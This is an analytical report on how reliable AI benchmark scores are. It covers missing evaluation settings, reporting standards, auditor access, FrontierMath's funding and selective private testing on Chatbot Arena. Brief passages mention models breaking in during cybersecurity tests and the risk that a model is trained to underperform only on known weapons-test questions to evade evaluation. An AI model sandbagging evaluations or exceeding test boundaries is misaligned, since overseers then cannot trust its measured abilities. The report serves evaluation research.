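Developers created or helped create 36 of the benchmarks they used to test their own models. A developer that does this controls both the test and the announcement of the results, though that doesn't make the test bad.

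Criticism seems to have had little effect on which tests developers chose. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions that year came after this report. But the benchmark was new and still spreading, so this doesn't show that developers read the criticism and ignored it.

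The study covers announcements and leaves out model cards, the longer technical documents where companies usually report safety tests. Its finding that no announcement featured a safety benchmark therefore doesn't mean the companies ran none. Its figures on how quickly new benchmarks spread should also be read with care, because the study counts SWE-bench Verified as a 2025 benchmark although OpenAI released it in August 2024.

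### Settings that get separated from scores

Two projects from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, are meant to keep scores and settings together. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public database in which each record covers one run. The record lists who ran the test, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the settings, and how to interpret the result. An optional file holds the individual prompts and replies. Software converts the logs of three common harnesses into this format, and volunteers add results from papers and leaderboards.

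The database accepts incomplete records, so readers can also see which details are usually missing. By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results, 98% of which did not identify the service that ran the model. A few large sources account for much of that figure. When Batzner and colleagues weighted the 31 source formats equally, an average of 27% of results included the name of the service and 23% included the temperature.

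Even the name of a measure can be ambiguous. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better:

perplexity = e^(L / N)

L is the model's total prediction error on the text, and N is the text's length. Some programs count the length in tokens and others in words:

| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

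The models' predictions are the same in both columns. OPT's perplexity is twice Llama's when the program counts tokens but only 1.4 times as high when it counts words. Someone who took OPT's figure from one paper and Llama's from another could compare 10.86 with 8.79 without any sign that the units differed.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes the second project, which turns such records into pages for readers. The default view has plain warnings, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." A research view lists the missing settings, but the site gives no grades.

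Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, even though few settings were required. Records for ordinary benchmarks needed only the temperature and the maximum length of a reply. Records for agent benchmarks also needed the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, but the plan and the limits were always missing.

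In 180 cases, both a developer and an outsider reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders' records contained, on average, 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' records contained none.

Some of these settings may be public elsewhere. A volunteer who copies a score from a leaderboard may not copy the temperature from the paper or the code. The 96.5% figure is therefore better evidence that settings get separated from scores than that evaluators hide them. Either way, a customer who sees only the score doesn't know the settings behind it.

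The records also show that scores are rarely checked by a second party. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, all the results came from one party. Of 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same metric, 94 had scores that differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. But only 7.2% of the model-benchmark pairs with several reporters exceeded that threshold. The two figures count different units, and the threshold ignores chance variation, so neither reliably estimates how often independent evaluators disagree.

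### What the reporting standards ask for

A database can't recover details that nobody wrote down. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what companies should report when they test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives to each other, so at most about 23 apply to a typical test.

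The STREAM standard is especially thorough about graders. If people graded the answers, the report should describe who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed. If a judge model graded them, the report should identify the model, explain the process and state whether anyone compared its verdicts with those of people or other judges. The report should also include an example question, the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and the result that would have changed the company's conclusion.

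Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used these criteria to grade three company reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the report separately, and the group then settled disagreements. They also invited the companies to object. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. The company reports came out before STREAM did, so the grades measure how far the companies were from the standard rather than whether they broke it.

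Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and 8 were fully met by at least one. No single report came close to the reports' combined record. For each company's best-documented test, OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. None of the reports gave an example question, fully described how the company had drawn out the model's abilities, or specified a concrete result that would have refuted its conclusions.

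One of the researchers' examples shows why such details matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. In the version OpenAI used, each question had one correct option. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which a model must select every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did disclose which version it had used, but a reader who didn't know it was the easier one could have concluded that the newer model was no more capable.

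The table compares STREAM with the coalition's two projects. All three are voluntary.

| | STREAM | Every Eval Ever | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Version 1, August 2025; chemical and biological benchmarks only | Public database, in use | Public site, in use |
| Graders | Who or what graded, how, and how well graders agreed | The metric, with its range and direction | The metric, and the settings of any judge model |
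| Scaffold and settings | How the company drew out the model's abilities | Sampling settings, and an agent's tools and test environment | Warnings when basic settings are missing |
| Machines | No separate question | The service or program that ran the model | No check on hardware |
| Statistics | Average score, uncertainty and number of runs | Standard errors and confidence intervals, where available | Warnings about large differences, without allowing for chance |

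The machines get the least attention, although a change in memory limits alone moved scores on Terminal-Bench by 6 points.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of voluntary US government guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results.

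*NIST benchmark reliability*, one response from Princeton researchers, asked for reliability to become a separate objective because accuracy alone is not enough. An agent that passes a third of its tasks on average may succeed on every attempt at far fewer of them, as DeepSWE-preview did. In a separate NIST publication, AI 800-3, CAISI fits statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks and reports that these statistical models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

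NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, published its own best practices for automated evaluations in July. These practices largely leave agents' scaffolds and test environments to other documents, including NIST's draft and a protocol from METR, so anyone evaluating agents has to combine several guides.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a legal duty to disclose. Companies choose whether to sign it, but the AI Act obligations it helps them meet are binding. Under the code's safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, signatories agree to send the EU's AI Office a report explaining how they ran and scored their evaluations and how they drew out the model's abilities. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Five samples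 might expose a broken prompt or a grader that rejects nearly everything, but there is only about a 23% chance that they would include a fault affecting one attempt in twenty. The public may see much less than the AI Office does.

### What an auditor can see

Even a complete report is the evaluator's own account of what happened, and outsiders can check only as much of it as their access allows.

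| Access | Faults it can reveal | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published report | Missing settings, vague definitions, no measure of uncertainty | Whether the evaluator did what the report describes |
| Tasks and code | Wrong answer keys, unfair tests, code that contradicts the documentation | Crashes and cut-off replies during the actual run |
| Run records | Cheating, refusals, container failures, misgraded attempts | Runs that the evaluator did not share |
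| Live reruns | Chance variation, sensitivity to prompts and scaffolds, results that don't repeat | Training data, and the company's own unpublished runs |
| Presence inside the company | Discarded runs, training data, server settings | Anything the company doesn't let the evaluator see |

These levels don't always build on one another. An auditor may be able to query a model without seeing the company's test code, or may have the code but no access to the model.

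An experiment by Batzner and colleagues illustrates the difference between code and run records. They reran 14 benchmarks on three models, using the same harness as the published results, and compared the scores for individual questions. On one reasoning benchmark, the official records for the Pythia models contained only empty replies, all scored zero. The local reruns produced non-empty replies and low scores above zero. Someone who saw only the official score would have concluded that the models had answered every question wrong.

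On another benchmark, the two runs followed the same recipe but used different questions, because a change in the data-processing software had altered the order of the rows from which the harness drew its examples. The records exposed both problems. But when records omit details of how the model was served, a researcher can see that two sets of replies differ without being able to find the cause.

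Live access lets an auditor vary the conditions, but the company decides when that access starts and ends. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that evaluates models, had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI switched off its biological content filter for the assessment, which made the results more informative because a blocked answer could otherwise have looked like a lack of knowledge. SecureBio found that the model outscored human experts on all of its fixed question sets, but considered the results on longer agent tasks less conclusive.

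Some faults are almost impossible to detect from outside. Suppose a company runs a benchmark five times and publishes the best score. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five will be about 1.7 points above the average. This could happen even if the tasks were sound, the published settings were accurate and the records of the winning run showed no problems. An outsider's rerun would probably score lower, but chance could easily explain the difference. Only someone with a list of all five runs could tell what the company had done.

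### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should embed outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing this unilaterally, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

How much these pledges make test scores more reliable depends on their terms. An embedded evaluator who attends meetings but can't search the run records may learn less than an outsider who can. Finding selective reporting requires a list of every run, including those the company abandoned, and finding contamination requires searching the training data. Checking the machines requires their actual configuration, which may differ from the written instructions. The evaluator also needs permission to publish unwelcome findings, or the public gains little from this access.

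An embedded evaluator may also become less independent over time. Someone who works beside the staff every day understands the systems better than a visitor, but may start to share the staff's assumptions about which problems matter. Rotating evaluators would reduce this risk, though each new one would have to learn the systems. A company could also have a second organisation repeat a sample of the embedded evaluator's checks.

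State legislation with audit duties, such as Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405, could make access less dependent on a company's goodwill. But an audit duty makes scores more reliable only if it covers the evaluation stack. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own safety policy might confirm that the company ran every promised test without examining a grader. A useful duty would specify which records the auditor may read and whether they may rerun tests.

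### Responsibility inside a laboratory

Outsiders usually get involved after a company has chosen its tests and settings, so much of the prevention has to happen inside the company. STREAM's criteria cover how long a company spent interpreting its results before it released the model, but not who was responsible for a test or whether a second team repeated it. Some of the five practices below have documented precedents, but making all five routine requirements before a release is a recommendation.

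We recommend that each evaluation have a named owner who knows which version the company runs, approves changes to it and answers reports of faults. The owner should be responsible for the whole stack, because an evaluation can fail where the benchmark and the infrastructure meet, even if the benchmark's author is careful and the infrastructure team is competent. In 2026, for example, a misunderstanding left test environments connected to the internet.

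We recommend making independent reproduction a condition of release, with a second team repeating the test before the score supports a release decision. There are documented cases of similar checks, such as METR running o3 in both its old and new software when it switched systems.

The second team should start from the written settings, because copying the first team's working setup would also copy any hidden mistakes. The teams also need to agree in advance on how large a difference between their results is acceptable. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, two correct runs will differ by more than about 4.2 points one time in twenty. A tighter limit would often raise false alarms and a looser one could miss a fault, so the teams should also compare results task by task.

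Terminal-Bench and Epoch AI already keep public logs of discrepancies. Every Eval Ever keeps conflicting results side by side, including both of LLaMA's disputed MMLU scores, and handles errors through explicit corrections and retractions. A company's internal log would include unexplained discrepancies, like the mismatch that led Anthropic to discover the effect of memory limits.

**Written reviews of failures.** Anthropic published an account of its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests, and METR published an account of the mistake in its time-horizon formula. These examples document reviews of serious or visible failures, while routine reviews of smaller ones, such as a grader that rejected good answers for a month, are a recommendation. A useful review would explain why the wrong score looked plausible and which check could have caught it.

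We recommend that companies reserve a fixed share of their evaluation team's hours for handling fault reports and rerunning tests, and delay a score when the team has used those hours for something else. McCaslin and colleagues describe evaluation teams working under intense time pressure because companies release models on aggressive schedules. Teams under that pressure will tend to finish the next test before they repair the last one.

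These practices would also make outside audits cheaper. An auditor with a discrepancy log can begin with the faults the company couldn't explain, and can ask a named owner questions that would otherwise take days of reading code to answer.

### Cost, secrecy and dependence

Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the evaluations in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The estimate leaves out agent benchmarks, failed attempts and human labelling, which can cost far more than simple questions. Nobody will rerun everything, so it makes sense to save live reruns for scores that affect a release or a large purchase. Sharing run records costs much less because the company has already paid for the run, though someone still has to remove private data and sensitive content from the records.

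Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret. A detailed record of a biological test could help someone misuse the model, and a scaffold may contain months of valuable engineering. But a company can usually publish the number of tasks, the number of runs and how it handled failed attempts without revealing the record or the scaffold.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company show sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in its report. Readers then have to trust the third party, but they no longer rely entirely on the company. Companies can also publish one example question with the dangerous parts removed. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 gave no example question from a private 33-question test about biological weapons, so readers couldn't tell whether the test required planning or only memory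 for facts.

An auditor's dependence on the company is harder to fix. A company that dislikes a report can refuse the auditor access to its next model, even if it never asks the auditor to change the report. The auditor may also need the company's permission to publish, as METR did for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

SecureBio follows written principles based on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, meant to keep its assessments independent and transparent. It has published reports separately from developers, including the one on GPT-5.5. This is a safeguard, but it doesn't determine who gets access to the next model. Contracts could guarantee access to several future models and set a short deadline for the developer's comments. Money from a shared fund would make the auditor's income less dependent on favourable reports.

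Benchmark makers also have some influence, because they can set a leaderboard's rules without a company's permission. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) estimates the influence of institutions in a registry of 248 benchmarks, based on citations and the attention their benchmarks received on GitHub. Influence was very unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.89 on a scale from 0 (all institutions have the same influence) to 1 (one institution has all of it). The estimate is rough because a language model identified the institutions.

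If a few institutions do have most of the influence, they could change reporting faster than a voluntary general standard could. For example, Terminal-Bench already requires any company that wants a place on its leaderboard to share its run records, whatever the company omits from its own announcement.

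## Public tests and secret tests

OpenAI's engineers could find faults in SWE-bench Verified because its tasks and tests are public, but this also allowed models to learn some of the solutions. Epoch AI keeps nearly all of FrontierMath private, which makes it harder to train on but also prevented outsiders from noticing that 42% of the problems contained errors. Developers who rely on benchmark scores have to accept one of these weaknesses or find an arrangement that reduces both.

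Public questions can make a model look much more capable than it is. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite an informal 2023 test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of ten recent ones.

Tests for AI models are also harder to keep secret than exams for people. Students remember a few exam questions at most. An evaluator who tests a commercial model usually has to send every question to the company that serves it. The company may store the questions, so a secret test can leak the first time anyone uses it.

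### Content and design

Truong and colleagues divide a benchmark into content and design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for comparing answers with the key, and the formula for the final score. The design is the description of the ability being tested and the evidence that scores reflect it. They recommend keeping the content private and publishing the design, using the SAT, the American college entrance exam, as their model. The SAT's owner keeps current questions confidential but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

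They place Stanford's HELM and Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards at opposite corners of this scheme. FrontierMath is not in their comparison, but its public documentation makes it easy to place:

| Benchmark | Content | Design |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | Public, including prompts, replies and scoring code | Public, with 42 scenarios and 7 metrics |
| SEAL | Private | Partly public: broad task categories and general method |
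| FrontierMath | Mostly private: 12 of 338 problems are public | Mostly public, including the prompt, code and token limits |

FrontierMath is close to what Truong and colleagues recommend, but many of its problems were faulty. Publishing a benchmark's design doesn't expose wrong answer keys or unfair graders, because those faults are in its content.

There is an economic argument for hiding even the scoring formula. Suppose a benchmark covers programming and medicine. A company that knows programming counts for 90% of the score will neglect medicine, while one that doesn't know the weights has a reason to work on both. Truong and colleagues cite a 2018 model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer in which this kind of uncertainty can work better than any transparent rule. The model assumes that the company dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the evaluator does. But people also need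 to know the weights to interpret the score.

SEAL's readers have to trust Scale AI, which also sells training data to AI developers. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Bansal and Maini, examines the risks of private evaluators. Truong and colleagues draw on it to argue that Scale AI's clients could gain an advantage from training data that resembles the tests, even if nobody leaks a question.

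### Who paid for FrontierMath

A "private" test can also be one that is available to a single company. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its model o3 with a score of 25.2% on the benchmark, when the previous best was 2.0%. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, released the same day, thanked OpenAI for its support. Earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

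The forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* objected that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not been told about the funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI had asked them not to discuss the problems by email. According to the post, most of them believed that only Epoch AI would run the benchmark. The mainstream press soon covered the story, including Meyer (2025) in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

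Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of the agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It can see the statements and solutions for all but 50 held-out problems, for which it receives only the statements. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November launch and received shortly before the o3 announcement.

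Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said in a reply to the forum post that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch AI also said in its statement that it was free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts can be true if Epoch AI could mention a company but not name OpenAI. It told some mathematicians about the company funding but did not do so systematically, which Besiroglu called a mistake.

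Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. One contributor asked how anyone could check this. Others pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on them, by running many experimental models on the problems and keeping whichever changes raised the score. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test on a held-out set of problems, which was still unfinished.

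Even a finished set of 50 problems can detect only a large advantage. If a model's true success rate is 25%, the standard error of its score is 6.1 points on the 50 problems and 2.7 points on the other 250. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of √(6.1² + 2.7²), or 6.7 points, so OpenAI's access would have to raise the score on the 250 problems by about 13 points before the difference was clearly more than chance. The held-out problems also give less protection as models improve, because a company that has the problem statements can use its strongest model to work out the answers.

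Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. It now discloses on its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Readers can consider this when they compare OpenAI's scores with its competitors', but they can't calculate how much difference the access makes.

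### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has no fixed questions to leak. A visitor writes a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which on the usual scale is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means that A should win 64% of the time.

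*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 2 million votes and 243 models, reported that companies could still select which results the public saw. Some companies tested several unreleased versions of a model at once and made only the best one public. In tests from January to March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

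This selection raises ratings because each rating depends partly on luck. The researchers showed this by submitting two identical copies of a model, which were rated 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059.

Arena's *Our Response* answered that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that publishes only its best result exploits this noise. The copies' ratings had margins of error of about 21 points. If a company submitted 27 identical models with similar margins, the highest-rated one would on average score about 20 points above its true rating.

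The size of the effect in practice is less clear. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions but, elsewhere in the paper, about 50 points from 20 versions. The two figures can't describe the same simulation, since more versions should produce a larger gain. Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread of ratings arbitrarily, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It adds that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. If a model entered with 2,000 votes that put it 20 points too high, another 8,000 votes would reduce the excess to about 4 points.

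When a company chooses the version of its model that voters really prefer, new votes don't remove the advantage. Arena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. But the version that wins votes may not be the best at other work, or even the one customers receive. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's operators as saying that the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer.

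The two sides also disagreed about access to the data, though less than it seems. Arena complained that the researchers had put the share of open models at 8.8%, and said the correct figure was 40.9%. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models whose developers publish only the weights, a total of 38.6%. Google alone received an estimated 19.2% of the data, and OpenAI 20.4%.

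Arena data could help a company train its model for the leaderboard. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a judge model instead of human voters. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data helps with Arena-style prompts, but it doesn't measure the gain on the leaderboard.

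Arena also denied having an unstated policy, pointing out that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But in the same reply it promised that a future version of the rules would explicitly allow several model versions per company, so the published rules were apparently unclear about this. The table compares the researchers' five recommendations with the policy that Arena published in April 2026.

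| Recommendation | Policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Not adopted: companies receive these scores privately and can withdraw a version |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Not adopted: the only limit is Arena's capacity |
| Remove open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose matchups that reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Models usually have equal chances, but new and leading ones can appear more often |
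| List every model removed | Adopted |

Arena now also marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. A company that lists a model before its public release must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records changes to the scoring method. In May 2026, for example, Arena began counting votes from a new kind of matchup and corrected for two biases in them, one of which favoured the model on the left. These changes make the released model's score more trustworthy, but outsiders still can't see how many versions a company tried.

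Both sides have a commercial interest. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. LMArena (2026), as the company was then called, reported annualised revenue of over $30 million from this business. By June the figure had reached $100 million, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. No published evidence shows that paying customers get better ratings.

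### Ways to check a secret test

A benchmark maker can let outsiders check a secret test in several ways, each of which requires them to trust somebody.

**A public sample.** The maker prepares all the tasks in the same way, picks some at random, publishes those and keeps the rest. A developer who depends on the scores can then read the instructions, run the grader and look for wrong answers. If the sample has n tasks and none is faulty, the highest plausible fault rate f in the whole set is given by

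(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

If a developer checks the 12 public FrontierMath tasks and finds no faults, they can be 95% confident that at most 22% of the benchmark's tasks are faulty. With 100 public tasks, that limit would fall to 3%. Both figures assume that the developer would notice every fault, which is optimistic for hard mathematics. The developer must also trust that the benchmark's maker chose the public tasks at random, since a maker could easily publish its best ones.

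**Release after retirement.** The maker uses a set of questions for a limited time, then publishes it and switches to a new one. LiveBench, which changes its questions monthly, works this way. Anyone can eventually check every question and answer, but a developer who chose a model before publication had to trust the maker. Writing new questions is also expensive. In the forum discussion about FrontierMath, a commenter used job advertisements to estimate that about 1,000 problems cost $400,000 to $2 million, or $400 to $2,000 each. At that price, replacing 50 problems a month would cost $20,000 to $100,000 monthly.

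**Sealed tests with delayed publication.** Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, propose a system called PeerBench, in which many independent test writers, or validators, check one another. A round lasts about a month:

1. Each validator puts down a deposit, then writes a private test and its scoring rule.
2. The validator publishes a hash of both. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. Outsiders can't work out the test from the hash, but they can later confirm that nobody changed it.
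3. The validator runs the test on every model registered for that subject and publishes hashes of the replies.
4. A public source of random numbers picks some questions for immediate release. Other validators compare them with the hashes and run them again.
5. At the end of the round, the validator publishes everything and never uses the test again.
6. Validators rate the quality of one another's tests. A model's final score is its average over all the tests, with better tests counting for more. Validators with poor ratings can lose their deposits.

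The random numbers prevent a maker from publishing only its best questions, and the hashes prevent anyone from swapping questions or replies after seeing the results. A developer can verify both protections. But a valid hash doesn't mean the answer key is correct, so faults may go unnoticed until other people read the test. Wohnig and colleagues also acknowledge that the protection against training on the questions depends on honest validators, because a validator could give a test to a company before the round begins.

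Wohnig and colleagues want every model to run in the same closed environment, but in their prototype, validators send questions to each company's own servers. A company could recognise a test and answer with a stronger model than the one it sells. Under the rule for rating reviewers, they gain reputation when their judgement is close to the group's, so someone who finds an error that everyone else missed may lose reputation. This could matter because FrontierMath's reviewers seem to have missed most of its errors. Wohnig and colleagues leave the details of a fair scoring system to future work.

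**Inspection by an auditor.** The maker shows the secret tasks to an outside auditor, who publishes a report. NIST, a government body, comes close to this in its face recognition tests. It holds the secret images, runs every company's software and publishes detailed results. A developer can verify who the auditor is, who pays them and what they checked, but must trust their skill and independence. The report should say whether the auditor solved a random sample of the problems without seeing the answer key or only read the official solutions.

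These methods work better together. A maker could publish a random sample and a hash of the full set at launch, have an auditor check the secret tasks while the benchmark is in use, and release everything when it is retired. The developer would then have to trust the auditor only until the release. The developer still couldn't tell whether a company had tried 27 versions of its model, so the maker would also have to publish every score.

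### Tests that are secret because they are dangerous

Some tests have to stay secret for reasons unrelated to contamination. A question that checks whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain information useful to an attacker. HELM, which otherwise publishes almost everything, withholds some medical questions to protect patients' privacy. Retiring such a test doesn't make it safe to publish, so delayed release and the last steps of PeerBench won't work. A random public sample won't work either if any task in it could be harmful.

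Hashes still work for secret tests, because they let a company prove to an auditor years later that it didn't change the test, without revealing its contents to the public. The company should add a long random string to the file before calculating the hash, since an outsider could otherwise guess a short question and check the guess against the hash. Developers and the public still have to rely on an auditor who is allowed to see the tasks to judge whether they are sound.

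A company usually wants a high score in mathematics, but a low score on a weapons test may make it easier to release a model. If the company knows the test questions, it could train the model to fail or refuse only those, leaving the dangerous ability intact. An auditor therefore needs some questions that the company has never seen, and has to run them without the company storing them.
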